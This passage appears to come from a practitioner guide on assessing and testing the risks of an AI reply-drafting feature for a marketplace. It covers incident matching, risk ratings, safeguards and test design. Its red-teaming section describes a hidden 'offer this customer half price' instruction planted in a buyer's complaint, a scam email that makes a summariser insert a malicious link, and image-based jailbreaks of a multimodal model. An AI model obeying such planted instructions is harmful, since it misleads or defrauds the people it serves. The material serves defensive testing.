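An engineer can make a crude prototype in an afternoon by pasting 50 invented conversations into the supplier's model, before anyone designs the interface. If seven of the resulting drafts promise money, the team has a real problem to discuss, though seven in 50 is not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen with real messages. Using invented conversations also means the company doesn't send private messages to a supplier before it has assessed the privacy risks.

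### Learning from past incidents

An incident at another company is useful only if something similar could happen in the new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) suggests asking what made the earlier failure possible, whether those conditions exist in the new product, and what would prevent a similar result. In one of the study's incidents, researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The reply drafter also writes fluent messages to strangers, so it carries the same risk. But the marketplace can limit how many drafts each account requests, which would make large-scale fraud harder.

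The earlier product can be quite different from the one being assessed. Tang and colleagues describe how Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. A voice assistant has little in common with a marketplace, but the incident is relevant to the heater because in both cases a system gives a plausible reply and fails to detect a physical danger.

RiskLens is software that searches for matches between AI incidents and products. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. It originally compared incidents with products on their descriptions and eight features, such as the technology, field and type of user. The researchers tested it against a simpler program that matched only the descriptions, using GPT-4o to judge the suggestions.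 GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens suggestion in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. However, RiskLens had learned what counts as relevant from GPT-4o's own ratings, so GPT-4o may have favoured suggestions that reflected those ratings. The researchers checked 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which reduces this concern, although their check was not independent.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. Participants rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. The study had no control group and only the participants rated the plans, so the improvement may have come partly from having a second attempt. Participants' criticisms were more informative than their ratings. They wanted to know which country an incident happened in, whether it affected vulnerable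 groups, and what safeguards already existed. The researchers added these and other details to RiskLens.

Public databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Serious and unusual cases are more likely to reach the news, so a team that relies on these databases would learn about phishing but never about the buyer who closed the app after an insult. News coverage can still broaden an assessment written by experts. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes an attempt to do this by training language models on the negative effects of AI that journalists had reported.

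### When the team does not want to look

A good method achieves little if people treat it as paperwork. Nahar and colleagues observed an organisation whose governance staff provided templates, training and personal coaching, but data scientists largely ignored the templates. One team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately said there were none.

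The researchers then tested whether vivid stories would help. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already committed to this kind of work, partly by advertising a study on evaluating machine learning in general. Each participant looked for harms in a project of their own, first without help and then with two stories about it written by a language model. Some received plain stories, and others received stories designed to be concrete, surprising and severe.

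| Result | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on the second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on a system that generates code, spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. He found the vivid stories implausible, but while arguing against them he realised that his system might work less well on code written by people who do not use English.

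Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second result. But this applied to both groups, so it cannot easily explain the large difference between them. The extra time is harder to interpret, because people may spend longer on a task when they are confused. A wider range of harms is also not necessarily more accurate. Both tasks were about fairness, so the study does not show whether stories help people find physical dangers or false promises.

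In a story for the reply drafter, a retired man might buy a second-hand heater for the room where his granddaughter sleeps and tell the seller that it sparks. The seller is on a bus, presses the button and sends the draft, which apologises and offers 20% off. The buyer accepts the discount and leaves the heater on overnight. The story is a good way to make an engineer take the missing warning seriously, but the team should not use it to judge how likely the event is, because it gives no information about that.

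### Language models as a source of ideas

Researchers have tested language models for finding potential harms since at least 2023. Buçinca and colleagues gave their scenes about five systems that classify things, such as job applications and medical conditions, to two groups of sources: 98 crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, and GPT-3, an early language model. Together they produced 4,113 descriptions of harm. The workers and the model found similar numbers of distinct harms, but of different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results said they would not have thought of some of the harms and stakeholders.

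Farsight added this kind of help to the software people use to write instructions for a model. It shows news about related incidents and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms that the user can edit. Wang and colleagues had seen a need for it when they interviewed ten people at Google who wrote such instructions. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing them.

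The main Farsight experiment involved 42 Google employees. Participants first looked for harms in an email summariser on their own, then examined a filter for toxic text using either a version of Farsight or a written guide, and finally looked for harms in an article summariser on their own. Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, scored the 989 harms from all the tasks for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool each participant had used. After using Farsight, participants were better at finding harms on their own. This is encouraging because a team will not always have the tool open, but the experiment measured the effect only within a single session.

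Lee and colleagues tested quality more directly. They asked 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts to choose and describe three privacy risks of an imaginary product, either a meeting assistant or a feature that selects who sees a social media post. Half used a worksheet, and half used an interactive version with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the 72 risks without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks from the group with the model scored higher for both relevance (5.09 vs. 4.06) and severity (5.46 vs. 4.49).

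The practitioners rated the two versions about equally useful, which suggests that a team's own impression is a poor guide to whether a tool has improved its work. The study could not show whether the model helped people miss fewer risks, because everyone had to list exactly three.

Govers and colleagues developed their tool with 28 people, then tested it with teams in ten workshops involving another 54. Teams assessed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys, and worked with or without a language model. For the chatbot, teams using the model listed 48% more items than teams without it, but these items included benefits and safeguards. They listed only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). Independent raters considered the risks from teams using the model more plausible and severe, but no more novel.

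The model helped less with the kidney system, where the number of risks rose from 42 to 46. The paper reports an overall increase of 22%, but its published counts give 41%. With only ten workshops across two products and three methods, one unusually productive group could have affected any of these figures. Teams that assessed the chatbot with the model also felt more confident, less anxious and more willing to recommend the product. This calls for some caution, since people can become more confident without finding the most important risks.

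All of these experiments used models that are now out of date, and current ones may well be better at suggesting possible harms. But even a better model lacks information about the marketplace's refund deadlines unless someone provides it.

### Anchoring and long lists

People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If a model's first ten ideas for the reply drafter concern bias and privacy, the team may spend the hour on those and never discuss the heater. Several participants in the studies worried about this. One of Lee's participants wrote down his own ideas first so that the suggestions would not create "bias in my head". One person in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues noticed that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

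A sensible order is for each person to write down harms alone for ten minutes, then for the team to fill in the grid together, and only then to ask a model about cells with few or no entries. Participants in the workshops preferred to develop their own ideas first, and an early version of the tool annoyed them by interrupting with suggestions. None of these studies directly tested whether this order finds more harms, and the professionals Buçinca and colleagues interviewed disagreed about it. But this order adds little work, and it preserves a record of what the team thought before seeing the model's answers.

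Models also make it easy to list too many possible harms. Buçinca and colleagues' interviewees warned that reviewing the list could become harder than coming up with ideas. One of Lee's participants found even 7 to 12 suggestions a lot to keep in mind. A list of 300 harms can be worse than one of 30 if reviewers stop reading before they reach a serious one.

In Wang and colleagues' study, participants exporting harms from Farsight could keep only those they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers. The reply drafter's team can apply the same filter after removing any entry that lacks one of the four parts. It can also merge entries that describe the same situation and output, but it should not merge the refund and the heater under "inaccurate advice", because that would recreate the useless entry.

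### Did the predicted harms happen?

None of these experiments compared the predicted harms with what happened after a product's release, and several could not have, because their products were imaginary. They measured the number and variety of harms, the time people spent, or how relevant and serious the harms seemed to raters. RiskLens included a test on products from a later period, in which GPT-4o chose its suggestions for 85.3% of 150 products. This shows that the software could still find relevant-looking incidents for newer products, but not that similar incidents then occurred.

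Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had students complete existing impact assessment forms for imaginary video chatbots. They found preliminary evidence that completing the forms changed how participants saw the risks, but also found limitations in how well the forms helped people foresee harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to comparing predicted harms with actual ones. It uses the same labels, including who is harmed and the type of harm, for 1,901 AI incidents and for the risks that companies disclose. But a company's public statement about AI is much less specific than an assessment of one feature, so the comparison cannot show whether a particular team's predictions were right.

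A marketplace could collect better evidence itself by checking, after launch, whether each confirmed harm was on the original list. If 12 of 20 were there, the team had foreseen 60% of the harms that came to light. Calculating the share of predicted harms that occurred would be misleading, because a harm that never happened may have been a bad prediction or one the team prevented.

### When to stop searching

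No list of harms is complete, and running out of ideas is weak evidence that a team has found most of them. In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, teams often used a language model when they got stuck, and it helped some of them continue.

A rough estimate is possible if two groups search separately. Suppose the product team lists 20 harms and the support agents list 15, of which 10 are the same. The agents found half of the team's harms, so they may have found about half of all the harms there are. That would make the total about 30:

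20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the groups have found 25 different harms, so about five are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the groups work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will find the obvious harms and may both miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is therefore more useful for warning that a search is incomplete than for reassuring people that it is finished. If the two lists have only two harms in common, most of the harms have probably not been found.

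For the reply drafter, the team can reasonably stop looking for harms once it has considered all 48 cells, used every source in the table at least once, and found that the last two sources added only new versions of harms already on the list. If either of those two sources reveals a new way someone could be seriously injured, the team should continue, starting with the people and situations closest to that case. It should also record which cells it left empty and why, so that anyone investigating a later complaint can tell whether the team dismissed the harm or never thought of it.

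## Rating the risks and choosing safeguards

The team planning the reply drafter cannot give every harm on its list the same attention, so it has to decide which harms matter most and what to do about each, then estimate how much risk will remain.

### Severity, exposure and failure rate

*Severity* is how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it, including how hard it is to undo. People rate it more consistently if each level has a written description. For Australian government staff, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes five levels for each kind of risk, from insignificant to severe. A marketplace could manage with four:

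| Severity | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | An annoyance or small loss that the person can easily put right | A lamp is smaller than the draft said, and the buyer returns it |
| 2. Moderate | Distress, or a loss that takes effort to recover | An insult, or a missed deadline for opening a dispute |
| 3. Serious | Injury, serious distress or a large loss | A buyer loses her savings to a fraudster |
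| 4. Critical | Death, permanent injury or sexual abuse | Someone dies in a fire after the draft failed to mention the danger |

Frequency has two parts. *Exposure* is how often the situation in which a harm can occur arises in real use. The *conditional failure rate* is the share of bad outputs among cases where that situation has arisen. Together with the number of uses, they give the expected number of harmful outputs:

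expected harmful outputs = uses × exposure × conditional failure rate

Estimating the two rates separately is useful because they have different causes and remedies. Exposure depends mostly on what people write to each other, so the team can estimate it from past conversations. The conditional failure rate depends on the product, so the team has to measure it by testing. Hiding the button in some conversations lowers exposure, while better instructions to the model lower the failure rate.

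### Three harms of the reply drafter

Suppose 40% of the 5 million monthly drafts answer a question about an item, and 5% of those contain a false claim:

5,000,000 × 40% × 5% = 100,000

The table applies the same calculation to two other harms. All the rates are invented.

| Harm | Exposure | Conditional failure rate | Bad drafts a month | Sent unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an item | 40% of drafts | 5% | 100,000 (2% of all drafts) | 30,000 |
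| Insult | 1 in 500 drafts, in heated conversations | 1% | 100 (1 in 50,000) | 30 |
| Bad reply to a suicidal person | 1 in 100,000 drafts | 10% | 5 (1 in 1,000,000) | 1 or 2 |

The last column is calculated as if sellers send 30% of bad drafts unedited, the same rate as for good drafts. That rate is probably too high for insults, since most sellers would notice one. It may be too low for harms that are hard to see, such as a cheerful reply to someone who has hinted at suicide. A seller can also edit a draft's greeting and leave a false claim in place, so more than 30,000 false claims may reach buyers.

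### How multiplication can bury the worst harm

One way to rank the three harms is to multiply the number of bad drafts of each kind by their severity score. Most false claims about items are minor, insults are moderate, and a bad reply to a suicidal person could be critical.

| Harm | Bad drafts a month | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an item | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
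| Insult | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Bad reply to a suicidal person | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The harm that could kill someone ranks last by a wide margin. The team would have to rate it more than 20,000 times as bad as a wrong description of a lamp to rank it first. Many people would consider that reasonable, but a scale that ends at 4 does not allow it.

A *severity floor* prevents this by setting a minimum rating for any harm above a certain severity, however rare it is. For the reply drafter, the team could rate every critical harm as high risk without multiplying anything.

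Some public bodies have similar rules. Ofcom's *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* includes the number of people affected in its measure of impact, but the regulator expects that potentially severe harm may justify a medium or high impact rating even if that number is small. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an older page for Australian officials, rates even a rare harm as a medium risk if it falls in either of the two most severe categories. If even one risk is medium or higher, the agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) requires officials to complete a full assessment, change the project until the risk is low, or abandon it.

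Human rights assessments put even more weight on severity. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, cites a United Nations principle that companies unable to address every harm at once should "first seek to prevent and mitigate those that are most severe" or those that delay would make impossible to repair. Under the definition in the UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact*, a harm can also count as severe because of how many people it affects. A very common minor harm may therefore deserve attention too, and a floor should not lead the team to ignore 100,000 false claims.

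A floor is useful only if few harms reach it. Someone could die after almost any message, so the team should require a believable sequence of events from the draft to the death or injury. The sparking heater meets this test, but the wrong lamp size does not. The team should also split broad entries where necessary, because a false claim that a heater is safe belongs above the floor even though most false claims about items are minor.

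### Rating grids and their critics

Many organisations rate risks on a grid called a risk matrix. One side lists levels of likelihood, such as "rare" and "possible", and the other lists levels of severity. The cell where the two meet gives the rating.

Some methods turn the levels into numbers and multiply them. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing the security of generative AI, multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. An attack gets a likelihood of 5 if automated tools make it possible with minimal expertise, and 1 if it needs significant resources and no public tools exist. This likelihood scale suits hidden instructions from buyers, but not the false refund, which requires no attacker. Multiplying also gives the same score of 5 to a trivial fault that is easy to trigger and a catastrophe that is very hard to cause.

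Cox (2008) analyzed the mathematics of risk grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. One reason is that each level covers a wide range. If "rare" means anything below 1 in 10,000, insults and bad replies to suicidal people get the same likelihood rating, although insults are 20 times as common.

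Cox also found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, grids can be "worse than useless", meaning they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Content risks often follow this pattern, as the reply drafter's three harms do.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and recommends replacing risk matrices with methods that use actual quantities. One problem is doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings, which only show order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rating has no clear meaning.

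The result can still look precise, even if every rating behind it is a guess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's method, which multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and how easily people can observe the problem to get a score between 1 and 64. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which applies risk scoring to tests of AI models, states that assessors assign likelihood scores from evidence, judgement and experience, and do not define likelihood in the statistical sense.

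Two people can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, as Cox notes. *Risk management*, a JPT article on a review of 30 oil-industry papers that used grids, describes another problem called centring bias, in which raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale. A team with this bias would rate most harms as moderate and learn little from the exercise.

Defenders of grids can cite *AI Harmonics* (2025), which argues for ranked levels of severity because it may be impossible to measure the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants exact severity figures, but it supports only ranking harms and does not justify multiplying the ranks.

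Likelihood is easier to define in numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), each likelihood level covers odds ten times as high as the level below. False claims that appear in 1 in 50 drafts are therefore three levels above insults that appear in 1 in 50,000.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well the British public understands grids. They showed 2,699 people invented flood risks as either a grid or a short text. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard grid were not significantly better at comparing risks than those who read the text. In the second, the researchers varied the labels on scales where each level was five times as large as the one before. Participants scored an average of 10.39 out of 18 when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, compared with 7.61 when they were 1 to 5.

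The new labels helped both people who read text and people who saw a grid, so showing the true size of each step seems to matter more than the format. But the participants were interpreting ratings that someone else had made, so the experiments did not test whether a grid helps a team produce correct ratings.

Rules can reduce disagreement between raters. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. The Australian state of New South Wales has replaced self-assessments that it called lengthy and subjective with a spreadsheet that assigns the risk category automatically, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Under the new system, public chatbots that collect sensitive personal information or influence advice are always high-risk. But if a rule is wrong, every department that uses the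 spreadsheet will make the same mistake.

For the reply drafter, the team should estimate the number of bad drafts where it can, describe severity in words, and apply the floor. It can present the results to busy managers in a grid, with the numbers written in the cells. Cox similarly concluded that people should use grids with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

### California's method

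In California, state bodies must complete the Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) for any generative AI system they buy, renew or build, and for free tools that handle state data. The method rates three things as low, moderate or high: the damage a security breach could do, the type of data, and the use. The overall rating is the highest of the three rather than a product of them, so a system rated low for breaches, moderate for use and high for data is high-risk.

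A public body that wanted to use the reply drafter would have to rate it as high-risk because private messages contain personal information. That rating is sensible, but it has little to do with what the drafts say and would be the same even if they never contained a false promise. The form includes a question about how the owners will find and reduce false output, but the answer does not change the rating. A marketplace could apply the rule that the highest individual rating becomes the overall rating to its own list of content risks.

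The form also records a "safeguard level", from "not identified" to "fully identified", separately from the risk level. This is useful because it keeps a long list of planned safeguards from making a dangerous system look safe. But the top level shows only that the agency has identified all the safeguards and documented them for implementation, not that they work.

### Choosing safeguards

Microsoft has teams match each harm in the template's summary table with a requirement in the company's Standard that would reduce it, and then develop other measures for harms that no requirement addresses. This is a good check that every harm has a safeguard, but it does not show which safeguard is best.

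The table lists safeguards for the reply drafter from strongest to weakest. The strongest remove the risky situation or make a bad draft less likely, while the weakest rely on someone noticing the bad draft afterwards.

| Safeguard | Use in the reply drafter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not offering the feature | Hide the button in conversations about rooms, jobs, injuries or suicide | Some users lose help, including people who do not write the language well |
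| Narrowing the task | Ask the seller to choose what she wants to say, such as "ask for a photo" | An extra step for every reply, and less help with unusual messages |
| Grounding in sources | Have the model answer from the item's listing and the seller's terms | Engineering work, more data for the supplier to handle, and mistakes copied from inaccurate listings |
| Instructions | Tell the model not to offer money or invent facts | Little to write, but the team has to repeat its tests after every change |
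| Input and output filters | Check the incoming message and the draft, and withhold the draft if either looks dangerous | Blocked legitimate text, slower replies, and possibly more errors in Spanish |
| Human review | Have the seller confirm any price, date or promise before sending | Slower replies, and users who learn to confirm without reading |
| Labels | Show the seller a reminder that AI wrote the draft and may be wrong | Space on a small screen, and a warning that people soon ignore |
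| Reporting | Let both people report a bad message | Staff time, and no help for the first person harmed |

Hiding the button works best when the app already has the information it needs. Room listings have their own category, so the app can hide the button there almost without error. Conversations about suicide have no such category, so the app would need a filter to detect them, and the safeguard can be only as reliable as that filter.

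Grounding the draft in the listing is the best remedy for most false claims about items. The model can copy the height of the lamp if the listing gives it; otherwise, the draft should leave a gap for the seller to fill. The California Department of Technology also suggests links to the source material and a set of approved answers to frequent questions. Links would let the seller check a claim before sending it, and approved answers would suit routine questions about delivery or returns.

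The team should include an instruction not to offer refunds, since adding one takes almost no effort. But a model may not follow it every time, and a buyer's hidden instruction may override it, so the team should not rely on instructions alone for any harm above the severity floor.

The cost of a filter is easy to underestimate when the danger is rare. Suppose a filter for suicidal messages catches 90% of the 50 that arise each month and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations:

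50 × 90% = 45 correct alarms

4,999,950 × 0.1% ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Only about 1 alarm in 112 is correct, even though the filter misjudges a very small share of all conversations. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the app only hides the button, 5,000 people have to type a reply themselves, a small inconvenience that is worth accepting to protect 45 people who may be suicidal. If the app suspended their accounts, the harm would be far too great. The team should also check which users are affected by the false alarms. If they are mostly people who sell kitchen knives or write in Spanish, the same users will lose the feature repeatedly.

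California's form requires state bodies to include human verification in the workflow of moderate and high-risk systems. That is practical for an office that publishes a few documents a week. But if the marketplace's staff spent 30 seconds on each of the 5 million drafts, the work would take almost 42,000 hours a month, and they would be reading private messages. The only realistic reviewer is the person who pressed the button, and she may be in a hurry. The app can help by highlighting "refund" and "tonight" so that she notices the promise.

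Labels are even weaker because the buyer never sees them. California's list of sample safeguards for public chatbots presents a banner advising people to double-check important information as a remedy for liability. A label may help a company defend itself in a dispute, but the team should not assume that it reduces false claims.

### The risk that remains

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* suggests a cautious way to estimate it: give every possible failure an initial likelihood of 1.0, as if it were certain to happen, and lower this only for measures already taken. The reply drafter's team has a better starting point in its estimated rates, but it can likewise count only the safeguards it has already implemented.

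Suppose the team adds the filter for suicidal messages. In 45 of the 50 conversations, the app now hides the button and shows the user advice on how to respond and whom to call. The other five still get a draft:

5 × 10% = 0.5 bad drafts a month, or 6 a year

This appears to be a tenfold improvement, but the calculation assumes that the model handles the five missed messages as well as it handled the original 50. It may well do worse. The filter will tend to miss indirect messages, such as the one from the seller who is giving everything away, and the model is also likely to misunderstand these. If it writes a bad draft in 40% of the missed cases, the result is 2 a month:

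5 × 40% = 2

Two safeguards that fail on the same messages protect people much less than you would expect from their separate success rates. The team should record the range of 0.5 to 2 and test the filter and the model together on indirect messages.

### The risk register

A *risk register* is a table that lists each risk with its owner, its safeguards and the residual risk. For the reply drafter, it might begin like this, with forecasts that are as invented as the earlier rates:

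| Risk | Owner | Bad drafts a month before safeguards | Safeguards | Residual risk a month | Residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an item | Engineering lead | 100,000 | Answers from the listing, and gaps for missing facts | 40,000 bad drafts, 12,000 sent unedited | Medium |
| Insult | Policy lead | 100 | Instruction on tone, and an output filter | 20 bad drafts, 6 sent unedited | Low |
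| Bad reply to a suicidal person | Head of user safety | 5 | Hidden button and advice for the user | 0.5 to 2 bad drafts, fewer than 1 sent unedited | High, because of the severity floor |

The owner should be a named person with the authority to fix the problem, such as an engineering lead who can change what the model receives, rather than a junior analyst who only updates the table. The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests recording who can stop the system if it starts to cause harm, and dividing such responsibilities among several people where possible.

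Ofcom expects a company's record to include the evidence behind each risk level, the existing controls, and how those controls changed the rating. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom especially wants stronger explanations for "low" ratings. For the insult, "low because the filter catches them" would not be enough. The entry should state how many insulting drafts the team tested, in which languages, and how many the filter missed.

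A team can do its work well and still record a high residual risk. Wiggin describes a video games company that had moderation and user controls but still recorded a high residual risk of illegal hate speech, because of the size of its service and the number of reports about voice chat. Ofcom presented this as good practice. An honest rating also ensures that the people who decide whether to accept the risk see it first. Under the Western Australian Government's *AI Assurance Framework*, for example, a government project goes to an advisory board if any residual risk is mid-range or higher.

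The register should also include the harm that the safeguards cause. The filter for suicidal messages affects 5,000 legitimate conversations each month, and this needs its own entry, with an owner who checks whether the number is rising. Otherwise, the head of user safety has an incentive to make the filter stricter, and nobody is responsible for the users who lose the feature.

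## Turning the assessment into tests

The figures in the reply drafter's risk register are forecasts. Once the engineers have a working version, the team can test whether false claims, insults and bad replies to suicidal people are as rare as it predicted.

### From a register entry to a test

The register lists a forecast of 20 insulting drafts a month after safeguards. Nobody can count a month of real drafts before launch, so the team has to restate the forecast as a claim it can test on drafts produced now. The team expects insults in heated conversations, which account for 1 in 500 drafts, or 10,000 a month. Twenty out of 10,000 is 0.2%, so the claim is that fewer than 0.2% of drafts in heated conversations insult the reader.

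The claim also determines the inputs, which must be heated conversations in English and Spanish. The team can take the grading rule from its written content rules. It then sets a threshold for how many failures it will tolerate and names an owner to run the test and repeat it whenever the feature changes.

| | False claim about an item | Insult | Bad reply to a suicidal person |
|---|---|---|---|
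| Claim | Fewer than 2% of drafts that answer a question about an item contain a false claim | Fewer than 0.2% of drafts in heated conversations insult the reader | The app shows a bad draft in fewer than 1% of conversations with a suicidal person |
| Inputs | 2,000 past questions chosen at random, with the item's listing | 1,500 heated conversations, mostly from old disputes | 300 conversations written with crisis counsellors, at least half of them indirect |
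| Grading rule | Bad if the draft states anything about the item that the listing does not support | Bad if the draft mocks, demeans or threatens the reader. A firm refusal passes | Bad if the draft ignores the distress or encourages self-harm. A hidden button with advice for the user passes |
| Threshold | At most 29 bad drafts | No bad drafts | No bad drafts |
| Owner | Engineering lead | Policy lead | Head of user safety |

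The team should set the thresholds before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, people with a launch date to meet will see two insults in 1,500 drafts as a success, and someone will find a reason not to count either one.

The threshold for suicidal people is stricter than the team's forecast, which was 0.5 to 2 bad drafts a month from 50 conversations, or 1% to 4%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of getting through 300 cases without a bad draft is only about 5%, so a feature that matches the forecast will almost certainly fail. The team may well want a threshold this strict for a harm that could kill someone, but it should expect to have to improve the filter before the feature passes.

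### Benchmarks and purpose-built test sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a common scoring method. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe what Microsoft's internal testers learned from attacking the company's products. They value benchmarks for making models easy to compare on the same data. But a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, and no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety. The marketplace could use AILuminate to choose between two suppliers, but the score would not measure how often the reply drafter promises refunds.

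A test needs its own inputs. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic wrote more than 200 prompts about candidates, voting procedures and dates, each in three wordings, and counted how often its models searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Using several wordings is a good idea because, as *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues, tests that phrase each request in only one way underestimate how much a model's safety depends on phrasing. The reply drafter's test set should likewise include "My lamp arrived broken", "lamps in bits, not happy" and the same complaint in Spanish without accents.

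Anthropic's figures cover web searches, which are easier to measure than whether an answer was right. A model can search the web and still give the deadline from the last election. Teams often have to choose between what they want to know and what they can measure easily, and the assessment should record which of the two a test measured. A purpose-built test set also covers only the situations its developers thought of.

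### Simulated conversations

Some failures appear only after several messages, and writing hundreds of long conversations by hand is slow. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI Applications* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way to automate this work at Microsoft. Experts on a particular harm write a template for a user's behaviour, with gaps for names and topics. One model plays that user and talks to the system under test. A second model grades each conversation against written guidelines, and the share of conversations that fail is the *defect rate*.

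A template for the reply drafter might read: "You bought {item} from {seller}. It arrived {fault}. You become angrier with each message." Ten items, ten sellers and ten faults would give 1,000 conversations. Another model would play the seller, pressing the button each time and sending the draft unedited.

Magooda and colleagues compared three unnamed models in this way. One reproduced song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant tests, against 17.9% for each of the others. Those two also had identical defect rates for books and news. The researchers took the matching rates as a possible sign that their test set needed to be larger or better, since two different models are unlikely to be exactly equal.

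They also warn that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system passed the current tests. The rates are useful for comparing versions and tracking repairs, but not for estimating how often harm will occur in real use. A simulated buyer may be more articulate than a real one, or may not write like people from some groups, in which case the test will underestimate harm to those groups. The team also can't tell from the defect rate whether the templates were badly designed.

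### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had examined more than 100 products in over 80 operations. The team found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that read both text and pictures usually refused dangerous requests when the testers typed them, but often complied when they wrote the same instructions on an image.

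The attack most relevant to the reply drafter is the hidden instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer's email that makes a summarising tool include a malicious link. On the marketplace, a red teamer could pose as a buyer and bury "offer this customer half price" in a long complaint about a lamp, then try the same instruction in Spanish, then in a pasted delivery notice. Another could use the feature as a fraudster would and count how many convincing messages a single account can produce in an hour.

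Red teamers should also play people who mean no harm. Microsoft's team held long conversations with a chatbot as a bereaved person and as someone considering self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a user triggers harmful content by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. The work can be distressing, so they recommend letting testers stop when they need to and giving them mental health support.

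A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how common it will be. If a tester obtains the half-price offer on the fourth attempt, the team still doesn't know how many buyers will try. Because models do not give the same answer every time, the team can have a program repeat the attack to measure how often it works. When Microsoft's testers looked for gender stereotypes in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times.

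A failed attack is even weaker evidence, since the next attacker may be more inventive. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) consider red teaming valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model which reads untrusted text can be made to write anything. That is a reason to limit what a hijacked draft from the reply drafter can do. For example, the app could highlight every offer of money and ask the seller to confirm it, so that she can catch an offer produced by a hidden instruction.

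### Tests with users and limited trials

These tests don't show what sellers do with a bad draft. The register is based on the assumption that people send 30% of bad drafts unedited, the same share as for good ones, and the team can check this before launch. It might pay 60 sellers to answer ten invented messages each on a phone, where one of the ten drafts includes a refund promise that nobody made. If 21 of them send that draft unchanged, the share is 35%, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from 24% to 48%. People also tend to read more carefully when they know someone is watching, so the real share is probably higher. This kind of test is unsuitable for the gravest harms, because it would be wrong to show a suicidal message to sellers who expect only questions about their products.

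A limited trial gives the feature to a small share of real users. At 1% of the planned volume, the reply drafter would produce 50,000 drafts a month. About 20,000 would answer questions about items, enough to measure the rate of false claims accurately and to see how people use the button. But the trial would include only about 100 heated conversations a month, and a message from a suicidal person about once every two months. A month with no reported harm to a suicidal person would therefore be little evidence that the feature handles such messages safely. The trial can also harm the people in it, so the team should start it only after the feature has passed the tests for critical harms.

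### How many cases are enough

Suppose the team tests *n* drafts and finds no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. The chance that *n* independent drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

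The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 300 suicide-related cases, the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. With 50 such conversations a month, that is at most 0.5 bad drafts a month.

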